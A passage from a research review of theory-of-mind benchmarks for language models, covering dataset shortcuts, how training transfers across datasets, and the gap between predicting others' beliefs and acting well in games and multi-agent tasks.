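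General-purpose models may take other shortcuts. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared nine models and found that those that reason step by step scored markedly higher without answer options. The researchers concluded that these models had been matching options to the story instead of working out the answer. This shortcut lowered their scores, so it cannot explain high ones.

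High scores may also come from the ability to track events in a story, which is neither a shortcut nor reasoning about beliefs. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) paired GPT-4o with a separate system that tracked the events in each story and could check them. GPT-4o's scores then rose to near human level on two benchmarks, so much of the difficulty in those tests was evidently in tracking events.

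### Training on a dataset with shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on ExploreToM. One has about 3 billion adjustable internal numbers (3B) and the other about 7 billion (7B). They tried three methods of training:

- In supervised training, the model learned to give the correct answer directly.
- In reinforcement learning with reasoning, the model wrote out its reasoning and then an answer. A program gave it one point for the right format and one for an answer that matched the key. The model made several attempts at each question, and training made the attempts with above-average rewards more likely.
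- In reinforcement learning without reasoning, the model answered directly and earned a point only for being correct.

They tested the trained models on new ExploreToM questions and on Hi-ToM:

| Training on ExploreToM | 3B, ExploreToM | 3B, Hi-ToM | 7B, ExploreToM | 7B, Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 38.5% | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| Supervised | 96.4% | 32.5% | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| Reinforcement, with reasoning | 93.2% | 31.3% | 94.3% | 35.3% |
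| Reinforcement, without reasoning | 95.8% | 32.0% | 96.1% | 34.0% |

Supervised training nearly doubled the 3B model's score on ExploreToM but lowered its score on Hi-ToM by six points. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect, and the larger model lost even more on Hi-ToM. Hi-ToM has a shortcut of its own, so its scores don't measure reasoning alone. Still, a model that had learned to keep track of beliefs from ExploreToM should have improved on Hi-ToM.

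Reinforcement learning on ExploreToM also made the written reasoning less logically consistent. Zhong and colleagues had stronger language models rate its consistency out of ten, and the rating fell from 4.5 to 1.0.

### Training on datasets that passed

Results were different on the datasets that passed. On OpenToM, the untrained 7B model scored 46.4%. Supervised training raised this to 83.1%, and reinforcement learning with reasoning to 89.1%. Both methods reached 95% on first-order questions. The difference came mainly from second-order questions, where supervised training scored 77% and reinforcement learning with reasoning scored 88%. Reinforcement learning with reasoning also scored higher on ToMATO, by 90.0% to 87.9%, and by larger margins on the two datasets with video.

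Reinforcement learning with reasoning also transferred better to other tests than supervised training did. Training the 7B model on OpenToM with reinforcement learning raised its ToMATO score from 67.5% to 70.4%, whereas supervised training on the same data lowered it to 56.8%. On ExploreToM, reinforcement learning raised the score from 62.0% to 71.0%, and supervised training raised it only to 63.5%.

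In another test, the researchers used GPT-5 to make small changes to stories that reversed the correct answer, such as changing "like" to "dislike". On the altered OpenToM stories, the score of the model with supervised training fell from 83.1% to 66.0%, while that of the model trained with reinforcement learning and reasoning fell from 89.1% to 81.2%. The supervised model's larger drop suggests that it had picked up superficial clues even though the dataset had passed the audit.

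Zhong and colleagues tested whether the trained model's reasoning contributed anything by removing the final answers from it and giving the rest to the untrained model. The untrained model's score on OpenToM rose from 46.4% to 74.7%, so the reasoning contained useful information, though it may sometimes have made the answer obvious. About half of the trained model's remaining genuine mistakes came from losing track of which character or object the question was about, for example by treating a second-order question as a first-order one.

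These results do not show that reinforcement learning is better than supervised learning in general, because the two methods also differed in whether the model reasoned before answering. The 7B scores on OpenToM were:

| | Answer only | Reasoning, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 83.1% | Not tested |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.7% | 89.1% |

When the model had to answer directly, reinforcement learning did worse than supervised training. The gap was wider with the 3B model, which scored 60.1% with reinforcement learning and 77.4% with supervised training. Zhong and colleagues did not try supervised training on worked examples of reasoning, because good examples are expensive to write and would have given supervised training more information to learn from. Without that experiment, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning and how much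 from reasoning.

### Earlier studies that seem to disagree

Sarangi and Salam reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in 2025. They also used reinforcement learning with reasoning on the 7B version of Qwen2.5, training one model on each combination of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM. Scores on the training datasets rose sharply. On OpenToM, which they held back for testing, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model when prompted to think step by step.

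Training on FANToM's yes-or-no questions did not improve the model's performance on a different question format, even with the same kind of conversation. Its score on yes-or-no questions rose from 27% to 91.5%, but its score on listing the characters who knew a fact or could answer a question fell slightly, from 43.0% to 40.9%.

All three of Sarangi and Salam's training datasets later failed Zhong and colleagues' audit, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Sarangi and Salam found that training on ExploreToM barely helped on OpenToM, while Zhong and colleagues found that training on OpenToM helped on ExploreToM. The comparison isn't exact, because Sarangi and Salam used only 900 examples from each dataset and tested on a longer version of OpenToM's stories. But their title is too broad if it means small models cannot learn anything transferable from such training.

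Lu and colleagues trained models of several sizes on a mixture of Hi-ToM and ExploreToM. With supervised training, a model with half a billion parameters improved from 24% to 88% on fourth-order questions, almost twice GPT-4o's score, although it had trained only on questions up to third order. With reinforcement learning, a model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 41% to 79% on Hi-ToM while its responses became 88% shorter. The small models had evidently learned to answer without writing out much reasoning, and given what Zhong and colleagues found, they probably used a shortcut.

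One of Lu and colleagues' results is harder to explain by shortcuts. A 7B model still wrote detailed reasoning after reinforcement learning, and GPT-4.1 rated that reasoning better than before. When the researchers gave the reasoning, without its conclusion, to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o-mini's score on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 77.3%. A larger model may therefore learn something useful even from data that contains shortcuts, although the researchers say it is unclear exactly what GPT-4o-mini gained from the reasoning.

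Sclar and colleagues found that supervised training on ExploreToM improved scores most on ToMi and Hi-ToM, which both later failed the audit. Scores on OpenToM, which passed, rose less, from 0.39 to 0.46 F1. We would expect this pattern if much of the gain came from rules that work on several datasets.

But Zhong and colleagues also used supervised training on ExploreToM and tested on Hi-ToM, and their model's scores went down. Shortcuts in the data cannot explain this difference, because both teams used the same two datasets. Sclar and colleagues trained a different model, Llama, and balanced the types of story. They also found that training worked better on ToMi when more of the stories contained differences in belief. The mix of examples may therefore matter as much as the choice of dataset, but nobody has tested this directly.

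### The dataset, the training or the format?

The evidence points mainly to the datasets. None of the three training methods transferred from ExploreToM to Hi-ToM, while reinforcement learning with reasoning did transfer from OpenToM. But the two training datasets also differ in other ways. For example, OpenToM includes questions about attitudes, which a model cannot answer just by tracking objects. A better experiment would be to remove from ExploreToM the questions that simple rules can answer, train on the rest, and see whether transfer improves.

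Supervised training may be part of the problem, since models trained this way transferred less well and did worse on altered stories, even on datasets that passed. But the successful alternative also used labelled answers. It rewarded the model for matching a fixed key, so someone still had to decide in advance what each character believed. Its success therefore suggests that labelled answers are more useful when the model can reason before a program checks its answer. It does not support the view that models cannot learn about minds from such answers. The alternative does not prevent shortcuts, though, as the results on ExploreToM show.

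Static tests need not have shortcuts, since the improvements on OpenToM also came from a static dataset. Fixed questions make shortcuts easier to find, because anyone can run a simple rule on them and count the correct answers. But the format also makes it tempting to generate thousands of stories from a few templates, which is how the shortcut in Hi-ToM arose. Interactive tests can have shortcuts too. In SymmToM, agents following a fixed script earned high rewards without tracking what anyone else knew.

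A limitation of all this research is that the tests of transfer were also static. A model that improves on both OpenToM and ToMATO has become better at answering questions about characters. Citing Riemer and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may also need to test whether a model can use theory of mind when it acts.

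## Does predicting others well lead to acting well?

Someone who can say where Sally will look for her marble can usually also help her find it, and psychologists assume this when they test people with questions. Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers cannot assume the same of language models, which may reason one way when they answer a question about a partner and another way when they choose a move. If so, even a static test without shortcuts reveals little about how a model will behave towards its partners.

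### Scoring predictions and actions separately

Riemer and colleagues define literal theory of mind by an error score. Over T rounds, a partner makes the moves a₁ to a_T, and the model predicts the moves â₁ to â_T. The literal loss is:

L = D(φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T))

φ selects the aspect of behaviour that matters, and D measures how far the prediction is from the truth. In their experiments, φ leaves the behaviour unchanged, and D is the percentage of moves the model predicted incorrectly. With a different φ, the same formula covers predictions of goals, beliefs or emotions, so it fits most static tests.

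They define functional theory of mind by regret, added up over the rounds:

Δ = Σ (r*_t − r_t)

Here r_t is the model's reward in round t, and r*_t is the reward of the best possible strategy against that partner. The researchers also calculate the regret the model would have had if it had always made the best reply to its own predictions. When this hypothetical regret is low and the actual regret is high, the model predicted well enough to play well but didn't.

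Some games hardly reward adapting to a partner. To measure this, Riemer and colleagues draw two partners at random, find the best strategy against the first and use it against the second. The average regret per round shows how much a player loses by treating one partner like another. Take rock, paper, scissors with partners who always repeat one move, and suppose the first always plays Rock, so the best strategy is always Paper:

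- If the second partner also plays Rock, Paper wins and the regret is 0.
- If the second plays Paper, the round is a tie worth 0 points. A win would have earned 1, so the regret is 1.
- If the second plays Scissors, Paper loses a point where a win was possible, so the regret is 2.

The three cases are equally likely, so the average is (0 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 1.0 per round. The prisoner's dilemma, which they also used, scores zero with partners of this kind. Betrayal pays best whether the partner always cooperates or always betrays, so adapting to the partner gains nothing. A model that cooperates out of habit will have high regret in that game even if it understands its partner perfectly.

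### A hundred rounds against the same move

The researchers compared the models in the 100-round matches of rock, paper, scissors with a simple learning program they wrote, which keeps a table of what has happened so far. The language models date from 2023, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret if it had followed its own predictions |
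|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| LLAMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| LLAMA-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |

Over the whole match, LLAMA-2 70B earned about 97 points less than perfect play would have, which is hardly better than random play. If it had acted on its own predictions, it would have earned about 5 points less than perfect play.

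Several models played an even mixture of moves. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, the strategy that no opponent can exploit, and Riemer and colleagues accept that it would be right against an ideal opponent. But people and many programs are far from ideal, and a player who ignores this gives up most of what it could earn.

The high prediction scores may not reflect any understanding of the partner. Language models learn to continue text, and a long run of "Rock" is easy to continue. The simple program scored slightly higher just by counting. The experiment therefore contrasts poor play with skill at continuing a pattern.

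To test whether the models were failing to use their predictions when choosing a move, the researchers put Mixtral's prediction into the prompt before it moved. The predictions were right 92% of the time, and following them would have given a regret of 0.119, but Mixtral's actual regret was 0.643.

They then ran an oracle condition in which they told LLAMA-3 70B, a newer model from 2024, the move its partner was about to make. Its regret was 0.238, or 0.153 when the prompt also stressed earning as much as possible. The simple program still did better, at 0.083, although it had to learn the partner's habit and the scoring rules.

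The model had nothing left to infer, so Riemer and colleagues blame the difficulty of reasoning over a long prompt. That explanation fits the prisoner's dilemma, where removing either the record of past rounds or the table of payoffs reduced regret from 0.767 to less than 0.25. But in rock, paper, scissors, removing the payoffs reduced regret only slightly, and removing the record raised it to 1.275, worse than random play, which the explanation doesn't fit. The model seems to have repeated whatever had won before and made little use of the payoffs.

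### Good play with poor predictions

The researchers also tested a reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Against partners who never changed their move, its regret was only 0.074 per round, slightly better than the simple program. Yet it predicted only 63.7% of their moves correctly, and following those predictions would have raised its regret to 0.544.

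Riemer and colleagues call this result puzzling and conclude that neither ability guarantees the other. They wonder whether training a model to reason damages its ability to predict. Mixtral's results offer some support, since its prediction accuracy fell to 33.5%, about the level of guessing, when it reasoned step by step. Perhaps reasoning leads a model to expect a change from a partner who has played Rock forty times.

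The reasoning model played well with only some partners. A tit-for-tat partner repeats the other player's last move, so anyone who notices can win every round by cycling through Rock, Paper and Scissors in that order. The model's regret against such partners was 0.906, compared with 0.224 for the simple program. In the prisoner's dilemma its regret was 4.789, compared with 0.248 for the program, even though it predicted 88.9% of the partner's moves. It did better than the program in battle of the sexes, a game in which two players want to do the same thing but disagree about which. This model is also an old one, and a small imitation of DeepSeek-R1.

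Even a player who always chooses the best move given its predictions can predict poorly and still act well, because many prediction errors don't change which move is best. Suppose a partner plays Rock 90% of the time and a player estimates 50%, with the rest split evenly between Paper and Scissors. The estimate is poor, but Paper is still the best move. But when two moves are almost equally good, a tiny error can lead to the wrong one. Riemer and colleagues take this as another reason to measure actions directly.

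A more recent experiment, *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026), separates prediction from action more precisely. Models played 50 rounds of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker wins a point by choosing the hider's place and loses one otherwise, and the hider's score is the reverse. Some opponents are programs that form beliefs about the model and update them by known rules, so the researchers know the exact probabilities of these opponents' next moves.

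After training on recorded games with the best moves labelled, a small Qwen2.5 model played better in both roles against the opponent it had trained on. The average squared error of its forecasts fell from 0.168 to 0.131, still well above the 0.052 it would have scored by always answering "50%". The model had therefore learned to choose better moves without learning to estimate how likely each move was. This comparison is a little harsh because it covers only six matches and takes the forecasts from the model's confidence in a one-word answer, which heavily penalises overconfidence. The results don't show whether good play of this kind requires modelling the opponent's mind.

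### Knowing what Mary knows

The gap also appears in short stories without a game or payoffs. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary takes the can to the supermarket checkout. The model answers three questions: whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gets half of them right on average. A later version of the paper also tested GPT-5.

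| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

A score far below 50% cannot come from guessing. The models judged Mary using information she didn't have, even though they had just correctly identified that she didn't have it. One of GPT-4o's written answers illustrates this error. Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the box. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would stay away and call animal control because of the snake, without accounting for the fact that he couldn't see it.

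Gu and colleagues call the second and third questions "applied" theory of mind. By Riemer and colleagues' definition, however, predicting what Mary will do is still literal, because the model is only observing. SimpleToM shows that a model can be right about what someone knows and still be wrong about how she will behave. This gap is within literal theory of mind, so SimpleToM provides no direct evidence about how models act.

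The researchers tried several remedies on three models. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state changed little. Reminding a model of its own answer about awareness helped much more, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. GPT-4o rose to 82.8% on behaviour but only 42.2% on judgement. The reminder hinted that awareness was relevant without adding new facts, so much of the models' difficulty was evidently in recognising that relevance.

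Zhou, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?*, had reached a similar conclusion by asking models to choose between actions. They built their test, Thinking for Doing, from about 500 ToMi stories. In one, Owen believes a suit is in the cupboard, but Nathan has moved it to a basket. Both men plan to use the suit soon. The model has to choose which man to help with information, rather than predict where Owen will look. The correct choice is Owen, since Nathan already knows where the suit is.

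GPT-4 answered 93% of the original ToMi questions correctly but made the right choice in only 50% of the new ones, where guessing would get 26% and people got 90%. The researchers then tried adding different hints to find out which step was causing the trouble:

- Telling the model that the useful information concerned an item's location helped a great deal.
- Telling it where Owen would look helped a great deal too.
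- Spelling out background assumptions, such as that both containers were in the same room, made little difference.

GPT-4 could usually work out what Owen believed when a question directed it to do so. Without such a question, it had no cue to consider his belief, which is the first of the two steps that Wagner and colleagues distinguish. Prompting it to predict what problems each character might run into, and then consider which action would help, raised its score to 71%. Thinking for Doing comes only slightly closer to participation than SimpleToM does, because the model makes one choice from a list and nothing happens as a result.

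### Putting a belief into someone's head

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of answering and acting, because it uses the same situations for both. It takes the program that generates ExploreToM's stories and reverses the task, so that the model receives a list of beliefs and has to bring them about, rather than reading a story and reporting beliefs. The model can send characters in and out of rooms, move objects and change their properties.

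To make Sally believe wrongly that the marble is in the basket, for example, the model could:

1. put the marble in the basket while Sally is in the room;
2. send Sally out;
3. move the marble to the box.

Harder goals involve a belief about another character's belief, or combine up to three goals. The researchers created 120 goals and set each in five places, including a hospital, a hotel and a wedding reception. For every goal, they also generated a finished story in which the goal is met, with questions about each part. A model passed the question version only if it answered every question correctly.

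In 440 of the 600 tasks, the goal included at least one false belief. These are the results of the four stronger models on those tasks, calculated from the published counts:

| Model | Passed by answering | Passed by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |

Three of the four models did far worse when they had to act than when they answered questions, as Riemer and colleagues would expect. GPT-5 did about equally well at both. It had the lowest score of the four on the questions but did best when acting.

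On individual tasks, too, answering correctly was only weakly linked to acting successfully. GPT-5 acted successfully on 82% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly and on 73% of those it had got wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 52% and 31%. Slater and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may do better when acting than when answering questions because developers increasingly train models to act as agents. The structure of the tasks may also have helped, since a model that acts can pick the simplest route to a belief, while a model that answers questions has to follow whatever story the program generated.

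Forty people did the same acting tasks by dragging figures around a screen, after passing two easy ones to show they understood the controls. They did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 and worse than GPT-5, with no clear difference from Claude Sonnet 4.5. People's success varied less between settings than the models' did, which suggests that the models relied more on familiar wording.

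This is a purer test of planning with beliefs than most games, because the task is defined in terms of beliefs and the model cannot succeed by copying what won before. But the characters do exactly what the model tells them to do. The instructions also name the exact beliefs the model should produce, so it does not have to notice that beliefs matter, which was the step that gave GPT-4 the most trouble in Thinking for Doing.

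### EnactToM's household tasks

*EnactToM* restores that step. Its 300 tasks are set in simulated 3D houses, and almost all of them involve two or three agents, each controlled by a language model. The agents have to get the house into a certain state, such as a picture frame on a particular cabinet and the fridge open. Each agent has some private information and cannot enter certain rooms. It can send only a few messages, and in over half the tasks it can message only certain teammates. The agents must decide for themselves whom to inform and when. In half the tasks, they also have private goals.

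The operator K expresses who has to know what. The formula K_a(φ) means that agent *a* knows the fact φ, because *a* has seen it or heard about it from someone. K_a(K_b(φ)) means that *a* knows that *b* knows it. The tasks nest K up to three levels deep.

An AI agent writes the tasks, and several checks follow:

1. A program checks that every object exists and that the levels of K match the requested depth.
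2. A planning program checks that a solution exists. It treats "*b* knows the bowl is on the table" as an ordinary fact, which *b* can establish by being in the room. Telling *a* about it uses up one of *b*'s messages. If some sequence of steps reaches the goal within the message limits, the task is solvable on paper.
3. Two language models grade the task on eight criteria. They reject it if, for example, an agent's private information includes instructions on how to coordinate.
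4. In a control run, every agent learns all the private information. If the agents still fail, the problem lies in finding or moving objects, and the task is rejected.

Without the last check, agents would have been unable to complete 51% of the generated tasks even with full information. The check works like an oracle condition, although revealing everything also removes the need to plan messages. An agent that fails in the normal run may therefore have understood its teammates but used its messages badly.

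Success in acting depends only on the final physical state of the house. After the task, the agents answer separate questions that come from the K formulas, such as what one agent thinks about the state of the fridge. The researchers ran each task three times. The percentages in their results table imply that they used 40 tasks from each of the benchmark's two splits, standard and hard, rather than all 150.

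| Model | Standard: acted correctly | Standard: answered correctly | Hard: acted correctly | Hard: answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
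| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

Some runs of the last three models were incomplete, and the researchers counted the missing ones as failures.

The benchmark's headline result is that no model solved any hard task in all three runs. This adds little to the averages in the table, because a model that succeeds in 7% of its runs would seldom succeed three times in a row on the same task.

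The hard split shows a wide gap between answering and acting, but the researchers built it in a way that exaggerates the gap. The task-writing agent worked from examples, and tasks that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed made up nine in ten of these for the hard split and eight in ten for the standard split. The pipeline also accepted a new task only if a target model failed it in the normal run and passed it with everything revealed. Both steps select for failures of action, not for wrong answers about beliefs. A benchmark built from questions that models had answered wrongly might well show the opposite gap.

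On the standard split, the seven models on average acted correctly in 19% of runs and answered correctly in 19%, so there is no overall gap. The two Gemini models, which were the best at acting, acted correctly more often than they answered correctly. Neither was among the models whose failures shaped the tasks, which may partly explain their lead. The answers are also an imperfect measure of belief, because the agents had to give them in a strict format, with the right terms in the right order.

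The records of individual runs are more persuasive than the averages. In one run, an agent knew that the picture frame belonged on cabinet 43 but wasn't allowed into the kitchen, where the cabinet was. It spent fifteen turns on other jobs. Meanwhile, a teammate guessed cabinet 40 and had the frame put there. By the time the first agent shared what it knew, the others had used up their messages. In another run, an agent twice asked a teammate to put a bowl down in a room the teammate couldn't enter.

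The researchers examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to breakdowns of this kind. That share is probably too high, because in eight cases an agent did a job without making sure that the teammate who needed to know about it had been told. Under the scoring rule, this can make a task fail only if it causes another agent to make a mistake. All the teammates were language models too, so the results do not show how any of these models would work with people.

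### Three explanations for the gap

van Duijn and colleagues list three possible reasons why a model might answer well and act badly. It may lack the ability after all, it may have the ability but not use it without prompting, or it may represent what others think without connecting this to its choice of action. They find some support for the second, because prompts that make a model think about its partner first often help. They suggest that models draw on what they know about minds only when a situation looks like a theory-of-mind problem. The results with reminders in SimpleToM and hints in Thinking for Doing fit this well.

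Evidence from inside the models supports the third explanation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) covers three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, playing simple repeated games, a form of poker and a word game with a hidden impostor. The researchers trained small programs called probes to read hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy or secret card, from the numbers inside a model just before it moved. In four of five comparisons, the probes were more accurate than the model's own answers to direct questions. If the model had acted optimally on the probes' readings, it would have earned more in about 95% of games.

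That percentage counts games and does not measure how much the model would have gained in each. A probe can also find information that the model does not use. To test whether the model used this information, Sobotka and colleagues altered its internal numbers to push it towards a particular belief, but this had only a weak effect on its choice of action. Stating the belief in the prompt had a stronger effect but did not consistently improve earnings. In the repeated games, the models had to reply with only one letter, and they tended to favour certain letters. They might have connected belief and action better if they had been allowed to reason in writing first.

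The hide-and-seek experiment suggests that a stronger model has a different problem. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's true beliefs in 54 decisions, it identified the best action in 96.3% of them, up from 66.7% without that information, so it could use beliefs it was given. When it had to infer the beliefs from earlier rounds, its estimates were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%, with an average squared error of 0.027 against 0.013. This looks like the first explanation, a lack of ability. But these beliefs were probabilities inside a particular algorithm, and a model could fail to infer them and still understand people reasonably well.

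If the second explanation is right, making a model state a prediction before it moves should help. In the same game, this had mixed effects. GPT-5.4 scored about nine more points per match as the hider, but there was no clear difference when it was the seeker. Qwen2.5-32B's score fell by about 27 points as the seeker and 32 as the hider against an opponent that repeats a winning move and changes a losing one.

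The oracle conditions suggest that as models have improved, their main difficulty has shifted from using information about the other player to obtaining it. LLAMA-3 70B played imperfectly even when it knew its partner's next move. By contrast, o3 in Moore and colleagues' persuasion game and GPT-5.4 in hide-and-seek used information about the other player well but did poorly when they had to find it out themselves. The games differ too much for a firm conclusion, and developers have released stronger models since GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in any of these experiments.

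## Do interactive scores measure mental-state inference?

Games can show whether a model acts well towards a partner, but not why. *Observer, Not Player* points out that a win rate combines pattern recognition, planning, opponent modelling and luck in a single number. A player may therefore succeed without any idea of what the others believe or want, or understand them well and still fail because it plans badly, forgets what has happened, explores too little or has a weak partner.

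### Taking food from a rival

One complaint about ToMnet was that it only observed other agents. Two of the critics, Jaan Aru and Raul Vicente, later helped build an agent that acts. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) bases the agent's task on experiments in which a subordinate chimpanzee takes food that a dominant rival cannot see.

In the simulated version, the subordinate is a neural network that learns by reinforcement on a grid 11 squares wide. It starts at the left edge, and a dominant agent and one piece of food appear somewhere in a 5-by-5 area. The dominant agent does not learn, and only its position and the direction it faces matter. The subordinate earns 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant agent cannot see, loses 1,000 for eating food that the dominant agent can see, and loses 0.1 for every step. An episode ends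 when the subordinate eats the food or after 100 steps.

After 20 million training steps, the best version ate the food in 93.4% of the cases where eating it was safe and left it alone in 99.3% of the cases where it was not. The agent had probably practised most of these cases, since 20 million steps amount to at least 200,000 episodes and there are only 26,400 starting positions.

A simple geometric rule would explain the success. The dominant agent sees everything up to 90 degrees on either side of the direction it faces, and nothing blocks its view. If it stands at *p* and faces in the direction *u*, and the food is at *f*, it sees the food when:

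u · (f − p) ≥ 0

Suppose the dominant agent stands at (6, 5) and faces east, so u = (1, 0). Food at (8, 3) gives 1 × 2 + 0 × (−2) = 2, so the subordinate should leave it. Food at (4, 3) gives −2, so it is safe to eat. Aru and colleagues point out that an agent could follow a rule like this without inferring anything about another's perspective. Labash and colleagues agree that the positions and orientation would be enough.

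In this small world, however, the rule exactly determines what the dominant agent sees, so an agent that follows it judges its rival's view correctly. Only a change in the situation would reveal what the agent has failed to learn. If a wall stood between the dominant agent and the food, for example, the rule would still treat the food as visible. The chimpanzee experiments included such obstacles, which the simulation lacked. The chimpanzees also needed no training on the task. Labash and colleagues therefore call their agent's skill "level 0" perspective taking, meaning that the agent needs long practice to do what children and chimpanzees do without any.

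### Tit-for-tat, landmarks and Hanabi

Aru and colleagues describe possible shortcuts for several other games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can score well with tit-for-tat, which only requires remembering its partner's last move. The player doesn't have to predict whether its partner will cooperate, though a researcher may expect it to. Two tit-for-tat players who start by cooperating will cooperate throughout, and a partner who always betrays can exploit a tit-for-tat player only in the first round.

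In another game, three agents have to cover three landmarks, one each. They are meant to work out where the others are going. Agents that have trained together could instead divide the landmarks according to the starting layout, for example by sending the leftmost agent to the leftmost landmark.

The hardest case is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints. A good hint seems to depend on what a partner already knows and how the partner will interpret it. Yet after enough games, an agent could learn which play usually follows a certain hint, and respond without considering why its partner gave the hint. Aru and colleagues doubt that harder games would solve the problem, since any game contains regularities that an agent can exploit.

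Nobody has shown that the agents in these studies took the shortcuts. SymmToM is a firmer example because its scripted agents earned high rewards without tracking what the other agents knew.

### Coordinating without predicting the partner

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that language models can also coordinate almost perfectly without reasoning about one another's behaviour. In its main test, DivvyBench, two agents running the same Qwen model have ten steps to take eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table. They choose at the same time and cannot communicate. Some targets can be taken only if one agent chooses them alone, so the agents have to split up. Others can be taken only if both agents choose them at once. The agents' instructions differ only in calling one the leader and the other the follower.

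The researchers compared several ways of prompting the model. In the theory-of-mind version, each agent compares its earlier predictions with what its partner did, corrects its belief about the partner, predicts the partner's next move and chooses the best reply. In the version they call Theory of Scene, each agent works through different questions:

1. Do the roles already say who does what, or do both agents have the same work?
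2. Does each target require the agents to meet, split up or take turns?
3. What division of labour for the whole team follows from this, and which part belongs to this agent's role?

Each percentage below is the share of 150 episodes in which the agents took all eight targets:

| Method | Agents must split up | Agents must meet | Both kinds of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
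| Theory of mind | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Theory of Scene, partner's past moves withheld | 98.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

On average, Theory of Scene succeeded in 99.6% of episodes and the theory-of-mind method in 71.1%. Withholding the partner's past moves made no significant difference, so the agents were not relying on those moves to infer what their partner wanted. Theory of Scene also did better in a game where five agents share a limited resource, which lasted for 85% of the available rounds on average, compared with 32% under the theory-of-mind method.

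Copies have trouble splitting up because, with the same information, they choose from the same probabilities. If p_k is the probability of choosing target *k*, the chance that two copies choose different targets is 1 − Σ p_k². With eight targets this is at most 7/8, when all are equally likely. To finish in the minimum of four steps, the copies would have to avoid each other with eight, six, four and two targets left, and the chance of that is at most:

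7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27

Agents that predict their partner's choice can still collide. If each expects the other to take the red ball, both may switch to the blue one. When the agents had to split up, their predictions after the first step were right only about 30% of the time.

The labels solve this by letting the agents make different choices. When the researchers gave both agents the same description and removed the randomness from their choices, Theory of Scene succeeded in only 0.7% of the episodes that required splitting up. Naming the agents A0 and A1 was enough to raise the success rate to 92.7%.

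These results show that a player can get a high coordination score without inferring anything from its partner's behaviour, but they don't show that thinking about minds is useless. Theory of Scene works because the partner is likely to read the situation the same way. The researchers built this assumption into the prompt, along with an instruction to put the targets in a standard order. A player with a good theory of mind might have realised that its partner, a copy of itself, would make the same prediction, and looked for a tie-breaker without being told to.

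### How much depends on the partner

Yuan and colleagues also replaced one of the two copies with a different model. The table gives the average success rate over all three kinds of episode:

| Method used by both players | Partner is a copy | Partner is Gemma-4-26B | Partner is the smaller Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 64.7% | 68.2% | 52.4% |
| Rejecting arbitrary conventions | 53.3% | 82.2% | 42.2% |
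| Theory of mind | 71.1% | 83.8% | 66.2% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.6% | 100.0% | 98.2% |

The method in the second row makes a player reject any choice that depends on a convention its partner might not share. It did worse than plain reasoning when the partner was a copy of the player, but much better when the partner was Gemma. A researcher who tested only copies would therefore have ranked plain reasoning higher. The score depends on both players, so a low score may reflect the partner as much as the model under test.

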